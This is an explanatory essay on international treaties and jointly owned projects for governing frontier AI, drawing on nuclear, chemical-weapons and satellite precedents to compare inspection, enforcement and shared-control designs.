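In March 1946 the US government published a plan for international control of atomic energy. Advisers led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, had written it for a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. The advisers thought inspection alone would fail. If countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out whether each plant was meant for power or for bombs, and a government could suddenly switch a plant from one to the other. The advisers therefore wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. A country that ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the plant's purpose.

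President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN that June, and Baruch added two conditions. Violators would face certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted states to destroy their bombs first and work out controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto, because it expected the other members to outvote it. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

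Historians still disagree over whether any version of the Baruch Plan could have succeeded. Baruch's terms made the plan easy to refuse, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. But Stalin had already ordered a bomb of his own and was unlikely to let foreigners own Soviet mines. The dispute about who moves first would probably return with AI, since the leading state will want inspections before it gives anything up, and its rival will want concessions before it admits inspectors.

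The advisers' best idea also works without international ownership. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be at a declared and monitored site. Inspectors who found one elsewhere would not need to prove what it was for.

### How Iraq passed its inspections

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre about twice a year and confirmed that the declared reactor fuel was still there. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq also built a large enrichment plant north of Baghdad.

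The inspectors saw none of this because their job was to measure declared material at agreed points. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere but had never done so to find a hidden plant, and governments with spy satellites told it little. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq even planned to take uranium out of the inspected fuel and build a bomb before the next inspection. The inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq had lost the war in 1991, when the UN gave them the right to go anywhere and a defector told them what to look for.

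In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories for centrifuge parts and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for particles of enriched uranium. This lets them look for signs that a declaration is incomplete, which earlier inspectors in Iraq could hardly do. By June 2025, 144 states had the protocol in force. It is voluntary, however, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

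An AI agency that visited only registered data centres would repeat the mistake nuclear inspectors made in Iraq, where they visited only declared sites. It would also have no equivalent of the test for particles of enriched uranium, which can stay in a building for years. Staff can delete the records of a finished training run and carry the weights away on a few disks, so inspectors would have to arrive during the run or soon after it ended.

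### A treaty that let five states keep their weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate disarmament in good faith, with no deadline.

This unequal bargain has worked better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty isn't the only reason, since American security guarantees also persuaded allies such as West Germany and Japan to forgo nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. In 2017, 122 states showed their impatience with the five by adopting a separate treaty that bans nuclear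 weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites that they choose to offer. An AI treaty that copied this arrangement would exempt all American and Chinese military sites from inspection.

Countries that forgo frontier AI would also give up more than countries that forgo nuclear weapons. Koonin (*Regulating AI Development*, 2026) points out that restraint in AI could deprive a country of better cancer diagnosis and faster drug development, whereas forgoing nuclear weapons means giving up only a means of mass destruction. Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and a former US energy official, concludes that limits on AI development would probably not survive domestic politics. A treaty could reduce this problem by letting everyone use existing models. It would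 also be wise to give the leading states obligations with deadlines.

### Three designs for AI

| | Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Chips for Peace | The halt agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding members | Probably US allies, without China | The US and democratic allies, with membership open to most states that follow the rules | The US and China, then as many others as possible |
| Frontier training | Allowed if it meets safety and security standards | Allowed if it meets safety standards | Banned above 10^24 FLOP |
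| Who applies the rules | National regulators, which the agency checks | National regulators, which the organisation and other members check | A technical body under a US-Chinese council |
| Main penalty | No imports of advanced chips | Expulsion, with loss of chips and models | Sanctions, then possibly force |

In Belfield's design, national regulators would approve training runs, and an International AI Agency would set common standards and check that companies and data centres met them. The agency would also help countries use AI, as the IAEA helps them use nuclear technology. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar members from exporting large numbers of advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Every chip would have a number in a registry, and the last registered holder would be responsible for any chip that went missing.

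This is more practical than it sounds because so few companies make advanced chips, whereas Belfield notes that each controlled nuclear good with civilian uses has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The United States has already tried to set access to chips by country. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule, described by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that put countries into three groups: close allies with almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia, and a large group in between. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. That December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. Governments would hesitate to organise their AI policy around chip access as a reward if a new US president could change who gets it.

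O'Keefe thinks states would not yet trust an international regulator to govern their AI industries directly. In Chips for Peace, members would negotiate standards and then write them into their own laws. Experts from the organisation would inspect, members would review one another, and powerful members would also use their intelligence services and diplomacy. Richer members would compensate poorer ones, for example with cheap access to models, computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a country leave with the chips and model weights it had received. Renting computing power to poorer members would be safer than shipping them chips.

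The halt agreement is the only one of the three that would work as a licensing system run jointly by rivals. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Larger runs would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medicine. Several models released by 2025 took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. A director-general could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries accepted it.

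Taiwan would make membership difficult in any of these designs because it makes most of the world's advanced chips, but few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's inspections of Taiwan's reactors, which take place under an agreement that also involves the United States.

### What armed forces would have to accept

O'Keefe's Chips for Peace proposal would place the weakest limits on militaries and intelligence agencies. He acknowledges that it works best if private companies do most frontier development, and that states may be less willing to regulate their own projects than to regulate their companies. The peer reviewers would come from governments that also want capable military AI, so they might not inspect very closely.

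Belfield's agency would have a mandate modelled on the IAEA's. The IAEA must try to ensure that its help does not "further any military purpose", but the AI agency would instead try to prevent development that was "unsafe or insecure". An army could therefore train a powerful model for war and satisfy the agency, provided it tested the model properly and guarded the weights.

The halt agreement would apply to armed forces as much as to companies. At sensitive sites, the technical body could use more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access, but the training limits would be the same. An army that wanted to use more than 10^22 FLOP to train a model on intercepted messages would have to let the technical body's staff examine the messages under supervision, which neither the United States nor China is likely to accept.

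Even so, armies could do a lot below the reporting threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each word fragment in the data. With 10^22 operations (FLOP), an army could retrain an existing model of 100 billion weights on about 17 billion fragments, or the text of more than 100,000 books. That is far more than it would need to train a model to stop refusing requests. The agreement would stop armies from building much more capable models, but they could still use today's models to rank targets or watch their own citizens.

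### Who can order an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the strongest inspection rule of any global arms treaty. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's 41-member council (31 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the United States has publicly accused several members of breaking the treaty. If inspectors found nothing, the suspect could claim that they had cleared it. A request might also reveal how the accuser knew where to look, and the accused could respond with a request of its own. Congress further weakened the right to challenge inspections in 1998 by allowing the president to refuse any inspection in the United States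 that might threaten national security. The treaty has still achieved a lot through routine inspections, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on this rule but reverse the vote. The council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either country could veto an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors. Once the council had agreed, the state would have 24 hours to let them in, but by then it might have known of the suspicion for days.

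The draft would be better if it kept the chemical treaty's rule that inspections go ahead by default. It already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, which could help if governments made all 20 as a matter of course. The New START nuclear treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and for most of a decade both sides inspected routinely, without having to accuse each other of anything. Asking to visit an undeclared building would always be more awkward than that, but less awkward if both sides made 20 such requests every year.

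Finding neutral inspectors would also be hard. In the 1990s, governments lent the UN many of its inspectors in Iraq, which gave it good experts but also let the CIA infiltrate the inspections. The body that replaced that inspectorate hired its own staff. For AI, Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, most of whom live in the two countries that would be inspecting each other. To hire 250 of them, the technical body would have to recruit one in twenty and pay them enough to leave some of the best-paid jobs in the world.

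### From publicity to force

The mildest penalty is publicity. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and banks become warier of customers there. It added the United Arab Emirates in 2022 and removed it in 2024, after the country tightened its rules. An AI agency could publish a similar list of countries that obstructed inspectors. The list would have less effect on a state that makes its own chips and models than on states that want foreign investment in their data centres.

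Treaty members can also suspend a violator's rights. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's vote in 2021, after investigators found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. Russia had vetoed the renewal of a UN team investigating such attacks in 2017, but the following year a majority of the treaty's members voted to have their own organisation assign blame. This allowed investigations to continue despite Russia's veto, but Russia could still block UN sanctions.

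Sanctions have a mixed record. They helped persuade Iran to accept limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006 but carried out five more tests by 2017. In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean weapons, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

Cutting off a state's supply of chips would be a more precise penalty, but the chips it already owns would keep working. Belfield argues that states cannot usefully stockpile chips, because new generations make old ones obsolete within years or even months. That is true over a long competition, but a state could break the halt agreement much sooner. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 could pass the agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours and complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The agreement would give an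 accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself.

Scher and colleagues recognise that keeping chips in use makes a fast breakout possible. If states destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI. The draft would leave the chips in use and rely on quick detection and the threat of force. Governments could take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and when they would stop.

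Force has often damaged the inspections it was meant to support. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 seems to have pushed Iraq into a larger, secret nuclear programme. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and US aircraft later joined in, both without Security Council approval. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and for months inspectors could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched almost to weapons grade.

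The legal basis for Protective Actions is also weak. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most governments deny that this covers attacks on a distant future threat. Countries that signed the halt agreement could accept a wider rule for themselves, but they could not bind countries that stayed out.

### Who enforces against a great power

None of these penalties works well against the United States or China. Either can veto any Security Council measure, and under the halt agreement either could also stop the council from finding it guilty. The draft addresses this by letting each judge the other. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, which would run their own verification and could act on their own conclusions.

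When one great power breaks an agreement, the other's main way to punish it is to stop complying too. In 2019 the United States withdrew from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, saying Russia had violated it. The withdrawal was a penalty in a sense, but it also ended the limits on both countries. An agreement to halt AI development would probably end the same way, and the state that had cheated would have a head start.

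The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed so that Russia or China could not veto the return of UN sanctions. If one of the deal's main participants complained of a serious breach, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

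Chips could enforce an AI agreement in a similar way, but more effectively. Scher and colleagues mention building chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or installing switches that would let the United States and China turn off each other's data centres. The victim of a violation could then impose the penalty without winning a vote. However, such a switch would also be a powerful weapon at the start of a war, and hackers might find it too. The idea is more realistic for small states that import all their chips than for two powers that would each expect the other to misuse it.

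Deterrence between great powers depends more on whether each side sees a violation early enough to respond than on a council's judgement. A treaty body would still help, because it could give both governments the same evidence. A government would also find it harder to dismiss an accusation as propaganda if inspectors from several countries supported it.

### Too early, too diffuse or too powerful

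Leicht thinks governments are not ready for a treaty body. Most of them barely reacted when the United States sorted them into groups for chip access, which suggests they did not understand what was at stake. Their views of AI will also change several times during the years it takes to negotiate a treaty. The EU's AI Act began as a technical product law and nearly failed once politicians realised how important AI was. Leicht would instead prepare short, separate agreements that leaders could adopt in a crisis, with the Iran deal as a model.

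Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, an agreement has to control how people use it as well as what they train, which is much more intrusive than controlling training alone. Secret facilities may also become more common. They admit that no government is ready to sign their draft and propose reaching it in stages. Belfield finds the IAEA's history encouraging because its first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. But the agency took until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding, to establish its standard inspection agreement, and there may not be that much time for AI.

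Leicht has been right about the politics so far. In 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for warnings, but not on limits. But if leaders suddenly wanted an inspection agreement, they would need trained inspectors and a list of where the chips are, and they could not create either quickly. Governments could start a chip registry and a training programme for inspectors now, without agreeing on what the eventual treaty should forbid.

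Koonin's main objection is that AI has no equivalent of uranium. He argues that models are files people can copy in seconds, the methods are public, and a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account". In his example, training a model with 70 billion weights on rented chips looks the same as running a weather forecast. Training such a model on 15 trillion word fragments, roughly what Meta used in 2024, would occupy 2,000 H100s for three months. This would cost nearly $9 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, and the cloud company would know who had paid. Inspectors could also use power sensors like the one Gargiulo and Kulp tested to distinguish training from other computing, but only at sites they had already found.

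Koonin's argument is stronger for the future, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a model needs. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold reduction every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would fall below their reporting threshold in a little over four years. Their draft therefore also bans research on more efficient training and better AI chips, so inspectors would have to monitor researchers as well as computing hardware.

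Koonin prefers narrow agreements, such as bans on using AI to design biological weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. Governments would find these easier to accept because they would lose little by complying. But these agreements are harder to verify than a limit on training, because a few people could break them with an existing model on a handful of chips. They would rely mainly on most states not wanting to break them.

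The research ban is also where an international inspectorate could do the most harm to ordinary people. States would have to forbid teaching or publishing prohibited methods and punish anyone who did either. The technical body could track where former AI researchers worked, and American and Chinese officials could interview them. A government that wanted to silence a scientist could accuse her of prohibited research, and might claim that the treaty required it to punish her.

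Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse these powers but think the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and joint control by several countries as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close and someone could control it. If it is decades away, people would live under the restrictions for a long time without facing an imminent threat. An independent court where researchers could appeal, and a research ban that expired unless members renewed it, would reduce that burden.

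The draft's protection for whistleblowers has a more immediate flaw. The technical body must keep their identities secret unless disclosure is strictly necessary, but it must also give the American and Chinese governments all its information relevant to compliance. An engineer who reported a secret Chinese project could reasonably fear that the Chinese government would receive her name or enough detail to identify her. A separate office with the right to withhold names from both governments could protect her, but each government would then have to act on accusations whose source it could not check.

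## AI projects owned jointly by several states

If two states owned an AI project together, each could have its own staff in the building, whereas inspectors have to work out what a rival is doing in buildings the rival controls. Neither state would gain by finishing first, because both would own the result. France and West Germany followed similar reasoning in 1951, when they and four neighbours put their coal and steel industries under a common authority so that neither could secretly arm against the other. Pooling would be much harder for AI. West Germany had lost a war, had no army and was still under Allied occupation, whereas nobody can make the United States or China accept a partner.

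A joint project that included both the United States and China could end the race between them. A project limited to US allies could spread the cost and give other democracies some say in how the US government uses the technology, but it could not end that race. Most of the detailed designs leave China out or give it a minor role.

### What a "CERN for AI" could mean

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve states founded it in 1954 because none could easily afford the largest particle accelerators alone. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. The founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to make its results public. These two rules let scientists from both sides of the Cold War work there. Both would be hard to keep at a frontier AI laboratory, because publishing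 the results would mean giving the weights to everyone. Even with these rules, CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine.

People use "CERN for AI" to describe very different projects. An opinion article in TIME applied it to the consortium proposed by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would have a monopoly that CERN never had, as the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP. The consortium would work on an isolated network at a neutral site, perhaps in Singapore. The United States and China could champion it, and any country could join. Its researchers would first try to match existing models with designs they could prove safe, and would stop if they failed. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside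 whether governments would agree to the ban.

Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of the risk of espionage. He proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western AI companies, and compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads and partners get work and access according to what they contribute. The partnership would start with a single pilot training run and expand every year or two if it went well. Chipmakers could later sell their newest chips to it first, which would draw in the remaining private developers without a ban. A junior partner's position in such a programme can be weak, however. Turkey helped pay for the F-35 and made parts for it, but the United States expelled it from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system.

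William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, published a more exact design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would own shares in it, vote according to those shares and hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would need the project's approval for any outside training run above 10^27 FLOP. MacAskill presents the design as tentative, expects many of the details to be wrong and does not plan to develop it further. In a footnote to *An international project to develop AGI*, also from Forethought, he says he has become more hesitant since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that AI research by AI systems will speed up progress less than he had feared, and that ordinary commercial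 incentives will make AI do what its developers intend.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave development to private companies. Under his open global investment model, people, funds and governments anywhere, including in rival states, could buy shares in the leading developers. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them.

| | Who pays | Who votes | Who holds the weights | Who may use the results | Military use |
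|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory on CERN's rules | Member states, by national income | Member states, one vote each | Everyone, after publication | Everyone | Forbidden |
| Consortium of Hausenloy and colleagues | Member states | Member states, under a treaty | The consortium, at its secure site | All members, after safety checks | Outside its stated purpose |
| Allied partnership of Belfield | The US, allies and companies | Washington probably decides after consulting the rest | The project, and possibly licensed bodies in member countries | Participants, with the US getting the most | Not excluded |
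| MacAskill's design | States and companies that buy shares | States, by shareholding | The project, with founders holding parts of the key | Members, with limited access for other states that follow the rules | No general ban |
| Open global investment | Private and public investors | Shareholders, some with more votes per share | The company | Customers, within the host's laws | Whatever the host allows |

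Bostrom's model would require the fewest new arrangements, since several developers already have foreign investors. But owning shares does not always bring control. In his example, shares carry one, ten or 1,000 votes. If a company's founders held only 1% of the shares, each carrying 1,000 votes, and everyone else's shares carried one vote, the founders would have 91% of the votes, and foreign investors would share the profits from AI with little say over it.

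### How Intelsat worked

MacAskill took his model from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells its history. In 1960 the American telephone company AT&T was planning a satellite system that would probably have served mainly rich countries. The US government wanted to reach poorer countries too, partly to keep them from turning communist. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three of its 15 directors appointed by the president. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat to own the satellites.

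Intelsat's members contributed capital and paid for their use of the system. In return they received satellite service, a share of the earnings and free access to the technology. COMSAT ran the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the network, estimated from its international telephone traffic. The negotiators also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share. Forethought puts that share at 60.1% at the start, though the annex to the 1964 agreement gives 61%. New members could together receive up to 17% of the votes, which would reduce every founder's share proportionally. At worst, the United States would have kept 83% of its 61%, or 50.6%, so it could not lose its majority.

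The US still needed some support from its allies, because fourteen kinds of important decision required its vote plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least one European member had to agree. After 60 days without agreement, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not block it forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

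In exchange for early control of Intelsat, the United States promised to renegotiate the terms later. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the US vote at 40%, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979 and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems. Intelsat had already succeeded by 1973, having launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. A Soviet rival, started in 1971, stayed small. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

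Intelsat shows that the United States can choose to share a strategic technology in which it has a large lead. Its allies would have more bargaining power over AI than they had over satellites, because American companies depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for their chips. But the United States had practical reasons to share satellites, since it needed ground stations in other countries to carry international calls. It can use an AI model at home without other countries' help. Armed forces also had their own satellite systems, which kept the most sensitive work out of Intelsat, whereas the same AI model can serve both hospitals and military commanders.

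The satellite renegotiation is the part least likely to be repeated with AI. In 1964, the American lead in satellites was widely expected to shrink, so the United States gave up control that it would probably have lost anyway. If AI systems took over much of AI research, the leader's advantage might grow instead. Forethought accepts that the United States would then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. MacAskill's draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but a state that had pulled far ahead by then could refuse to give anything up.

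### Who could pass or block a decision

In MacAskill's design, the United States would own 52% of the shares and the other eight founders would together own 15%. The project would reserve 10% for countries that follow its rules, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies would share the profits but have no votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. They include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting what the model specification may contain, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. Starting a training run is not on the list, although the project's safety policy would need a two-thirds vote.

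How much the two-thirds rule restrains Washington depends on who buys the 23%. It is also unclear whether the countries that share the 10% would vote. The table is based on the assumption that the project counts only voting shares.

| Who votes | US share of the votes | Extra votes the US needs for two-thirds | Could all the others together block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founders only | 78% | None | No |
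| The founders, and countries that buy the whole 23% | 58% | 9% | Yes |
| The same, plus the countries that share the 10% | 52% | 15% | Yes |

The first row describes the project on its opening day, if the reserved 23% carries no votes until someone buys it. It also describes the project if companies buy the whole 23%. In both cases, the United States could make even major decisions alone. In the last row, the nine founders together have 67%, barely above two-thirds, so to make a major decision they would all have to agree or get some support from outside the group.

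MacAskill's main proposal closes this gap by also requiring two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to approve a major decision. The United States would then need five partners however many votes it had, and any four founders could block a decision. New Zealand's consent would count as much as Germany's. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves this rule out, and without it the allies' influence could depend on how many shares companies bought.

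The main argument for sharing control depends on whether the United States can decide alone. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, suppose for illustration that any democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into a dictatorship. If four leaders had to agree, the chance that all of them would want this is 0.16%. But if the United States can decide alone, the chance stays at 20%, however many other states belong to the project. If it needs the agreement of five of the other eight founders, the chance is about 0.2%, as long as the leaders decide independently. They might not, since several founders depend on the United States for their defence and an American president could threaten to withdraw it.

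### If the host seizes the project

A joint project's voting rules cannot physically stop a government from sending soldiers to seize a data centre on its own territory. In 1956 Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company, although the British government owned about 44% of it and French investors owned most of the rest. Britain and France invaded alongside Israel but withdrew under American pressure, and Egypt kept the canal. No country could put comparable pressure on the United States if it seized a joint AI project.

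The United States has cut partners out of a joint weapons project before. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use an atomic bomb without the other's consent, and British scientists joined the Manhattan Project. After the war, Belfield notes, the United States excluded Britain and Canada from decisions and denied them the bomb. Congress banned sharing most nuclear information in 1946, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

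MacAskill's design includes three protections against an American takeover. Half the computing power would be outside the United States. The leaders of all nine founding states would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide the key so nobody could unlock them unless six founders agreed.

The divided key protects only a stored copy, so American soldiers who took over a data centre in Texas might be able to use the weights of a model that was already running. The allies would then have to rely on the switches, which could stop the machines but not recover a copy that someone had already moved. If each of the nine had a 2% chance a year of pressing the switch by mistake or losing control of it to hackers, the project would have a 17% chance of an unwanted shutdown each year.

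MacAskill thinks the United States might reject such switches. Forethought describes a milder version, suggested by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. That would be easier to accept, but if the United States owned half the chips, it would keep half the computing power after a seizure. The United States may also object to the divided key, because six of the other eight founders could unlock the weights without American consent.

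Bostrom relies on property law to deter the host state from seizing the developer. Rich and influential people in many countries would own shares in the developer, and they would lose money if the host seized it. He would also spread data centres across several countries to make a seizure harder. These measures could discourage outright nationalisation, but a government can control a company without taking its shares. When the US government took Anthropic's frontier models offline in 2026, a foreign shareholder could have done little about it.

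### If a member copies the weights

A joint project gives more governments a chance to steal from it, or to let someone else do so. In the 1970s the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to build a bomb and later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. None of Urenco's three governments had wanted this, but Khan was able to get the designs through one supplier in one member country.

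Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States and have its security agencies guard them. Staff would face strict vetting, possibly including their finances and private lives, and might work in windowless secure rooms without their phones. Hausenloy and colleagues would divide researchers into separate groups, restrict what they could do after leaving, and vet findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. Such rules would put off some of the best researchers, since companies could pay them more and impose fewer restrictions.

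The project could also limit access to the finished model by keeping the weights at a single site and letting members send the model questions over a network. Belfield mentions another option, transferring the weights to licensed bodies in each member country so they can adapt the model and run it closer to its users. Inspectors would then have to stop those bodies from copying the weights or training dangerous abilities into them. Remote access seems much safer for the most capable models.

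Keeping all the chips and weights in the United States would also make the host more powerful. It would make theft by a partner harder but seizure by the host easier, while spreading them among the founders would do the reverse. MacAskill's proposal to divide the key is meant to protect against both, but it works best when the model is switched off. The founders would still have to decide whether Chinese espionage or seizure by a future American president worried them more.

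### What happens to countries outside

A coalition can slow down only if it is far enough ahead. MacAskill therefore wants the project to train models with perhaps three or ten times as much compute as anyone would otherwise use. If a rival started with the compute that the project would otherwise have used and quadrupled it every year, a threefold lead would last about nine and a half months and a tenfold lead about 20. Those months could be very valuable for testing a dangerous model, but a rival that stole the weights would eliminate the lead immediately. The larger training runs would also bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill says he would gladly accept in exchange for more control over the last stages.

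An allied project could make the race with its rivals more dangerous. In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, when no team knows how capable anyone is, safety depends on the number of teams multiplied by the enmity between them. Merging five teams into two blocs would therefore make the race safer only if enmity rose by less than a factor of 2.5. A rise from 0.4 to the model's maximum of 1, for example, would cancel the gain. Nobody can measure enmity that precisely, but the project would have to frighten Beijing far less than its size suggests.

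To win over countries outside the project, MacAskill would offer them cheap but restricted access to the models, some of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, provided they did not train above the limit or attack members. Countries that did either would lose all AI-related trade. For most qualifying countries, the profit share would be small, and worth less than the promise about sovereignty if they believed it. Half of the 10% of profits reserved for them would be divided equally and half by population. If 180 countries qualified and the project earned a trillion dollars a year, a country of 50 million people would receive almost $600 million, or about $12 per person.

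China could join MacAskill's project, but not as a founder. Even if it bought the entire 23% and every country sharing the 10% voted with it, they would have 33% of the votes, and blocking a major decision takes slightly more than a third. China would also have no part of the key and no access to the shutdown switches. It would almost certainly prefer its own project to helping pay for a technology that a rival controlled.

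The International Space Station is a precedent for a jointly owned AI project. The United States and Russia have kept it running through years of hostility, partly because each has supplied equipment that the other needed. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from most cooperation with China, which then built its own station, completed in 2022. A state excluded from a joint AI project might also start its own, and a second superintelligence project might threaten other states in a way that a second space station does not.

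Belfield thinks an allied project would worry China less than a purely American one. A president could not easily plan a surprise attack with AI if he first had to persuade several governments and companies. The project would also produce internal records of its training runs and safety tests, some of which it could show to Beijing. These records could be useful, especially if inspectors could check them. But the need to persuade allies would restrain a president only if they had a real say, and in Belfield's design the US government would probably make the decisions. China might also see the alliance as a larger enemy rather than a more cautious one.

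Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China nonetheless recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. If Rendall and colleagues are right, an allied project that openly aimed to reach superintelligence first could prompt China to start racing. If China is already set on racing, excluding it from the project would be less of a provocation, but the allies would still need a separate agreement with it, backed by inspections, before either side could safely slow down.

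### One project or several

A single international project, like a merger inside one country, could pause more easily and would have only one set of weights to guard. It could also keep the most dangerous uses of AI off the market. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, placing the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, freedom from harmful racing and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement. He acknowledges that merging the remaining developers into one project would concentrate power further.

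MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the project's board would decide what its AI was trained to do. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, the board might soon control systems able to replace most workers, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a competitor. The first AGI project would then in effect be a world government that nobody had voted for. They admit that this scenario is speculative and depends on how fast and how concentrated the improvement is.

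One proposal is that a frontier AI project should belong to several democracies, with fixed votes and a temporary constitution. Its proponents prefer governments to companies because company boards were never designed to hold political power, and they expect a government to take over a private project anyway once it becomes powerful enough. They also cite a survey in 24 countries, in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. The figure was only 31% in the countries most likely to join the project, but that still leaves almost a third of the public there open to the kind of rule the project is supposed to prevent.

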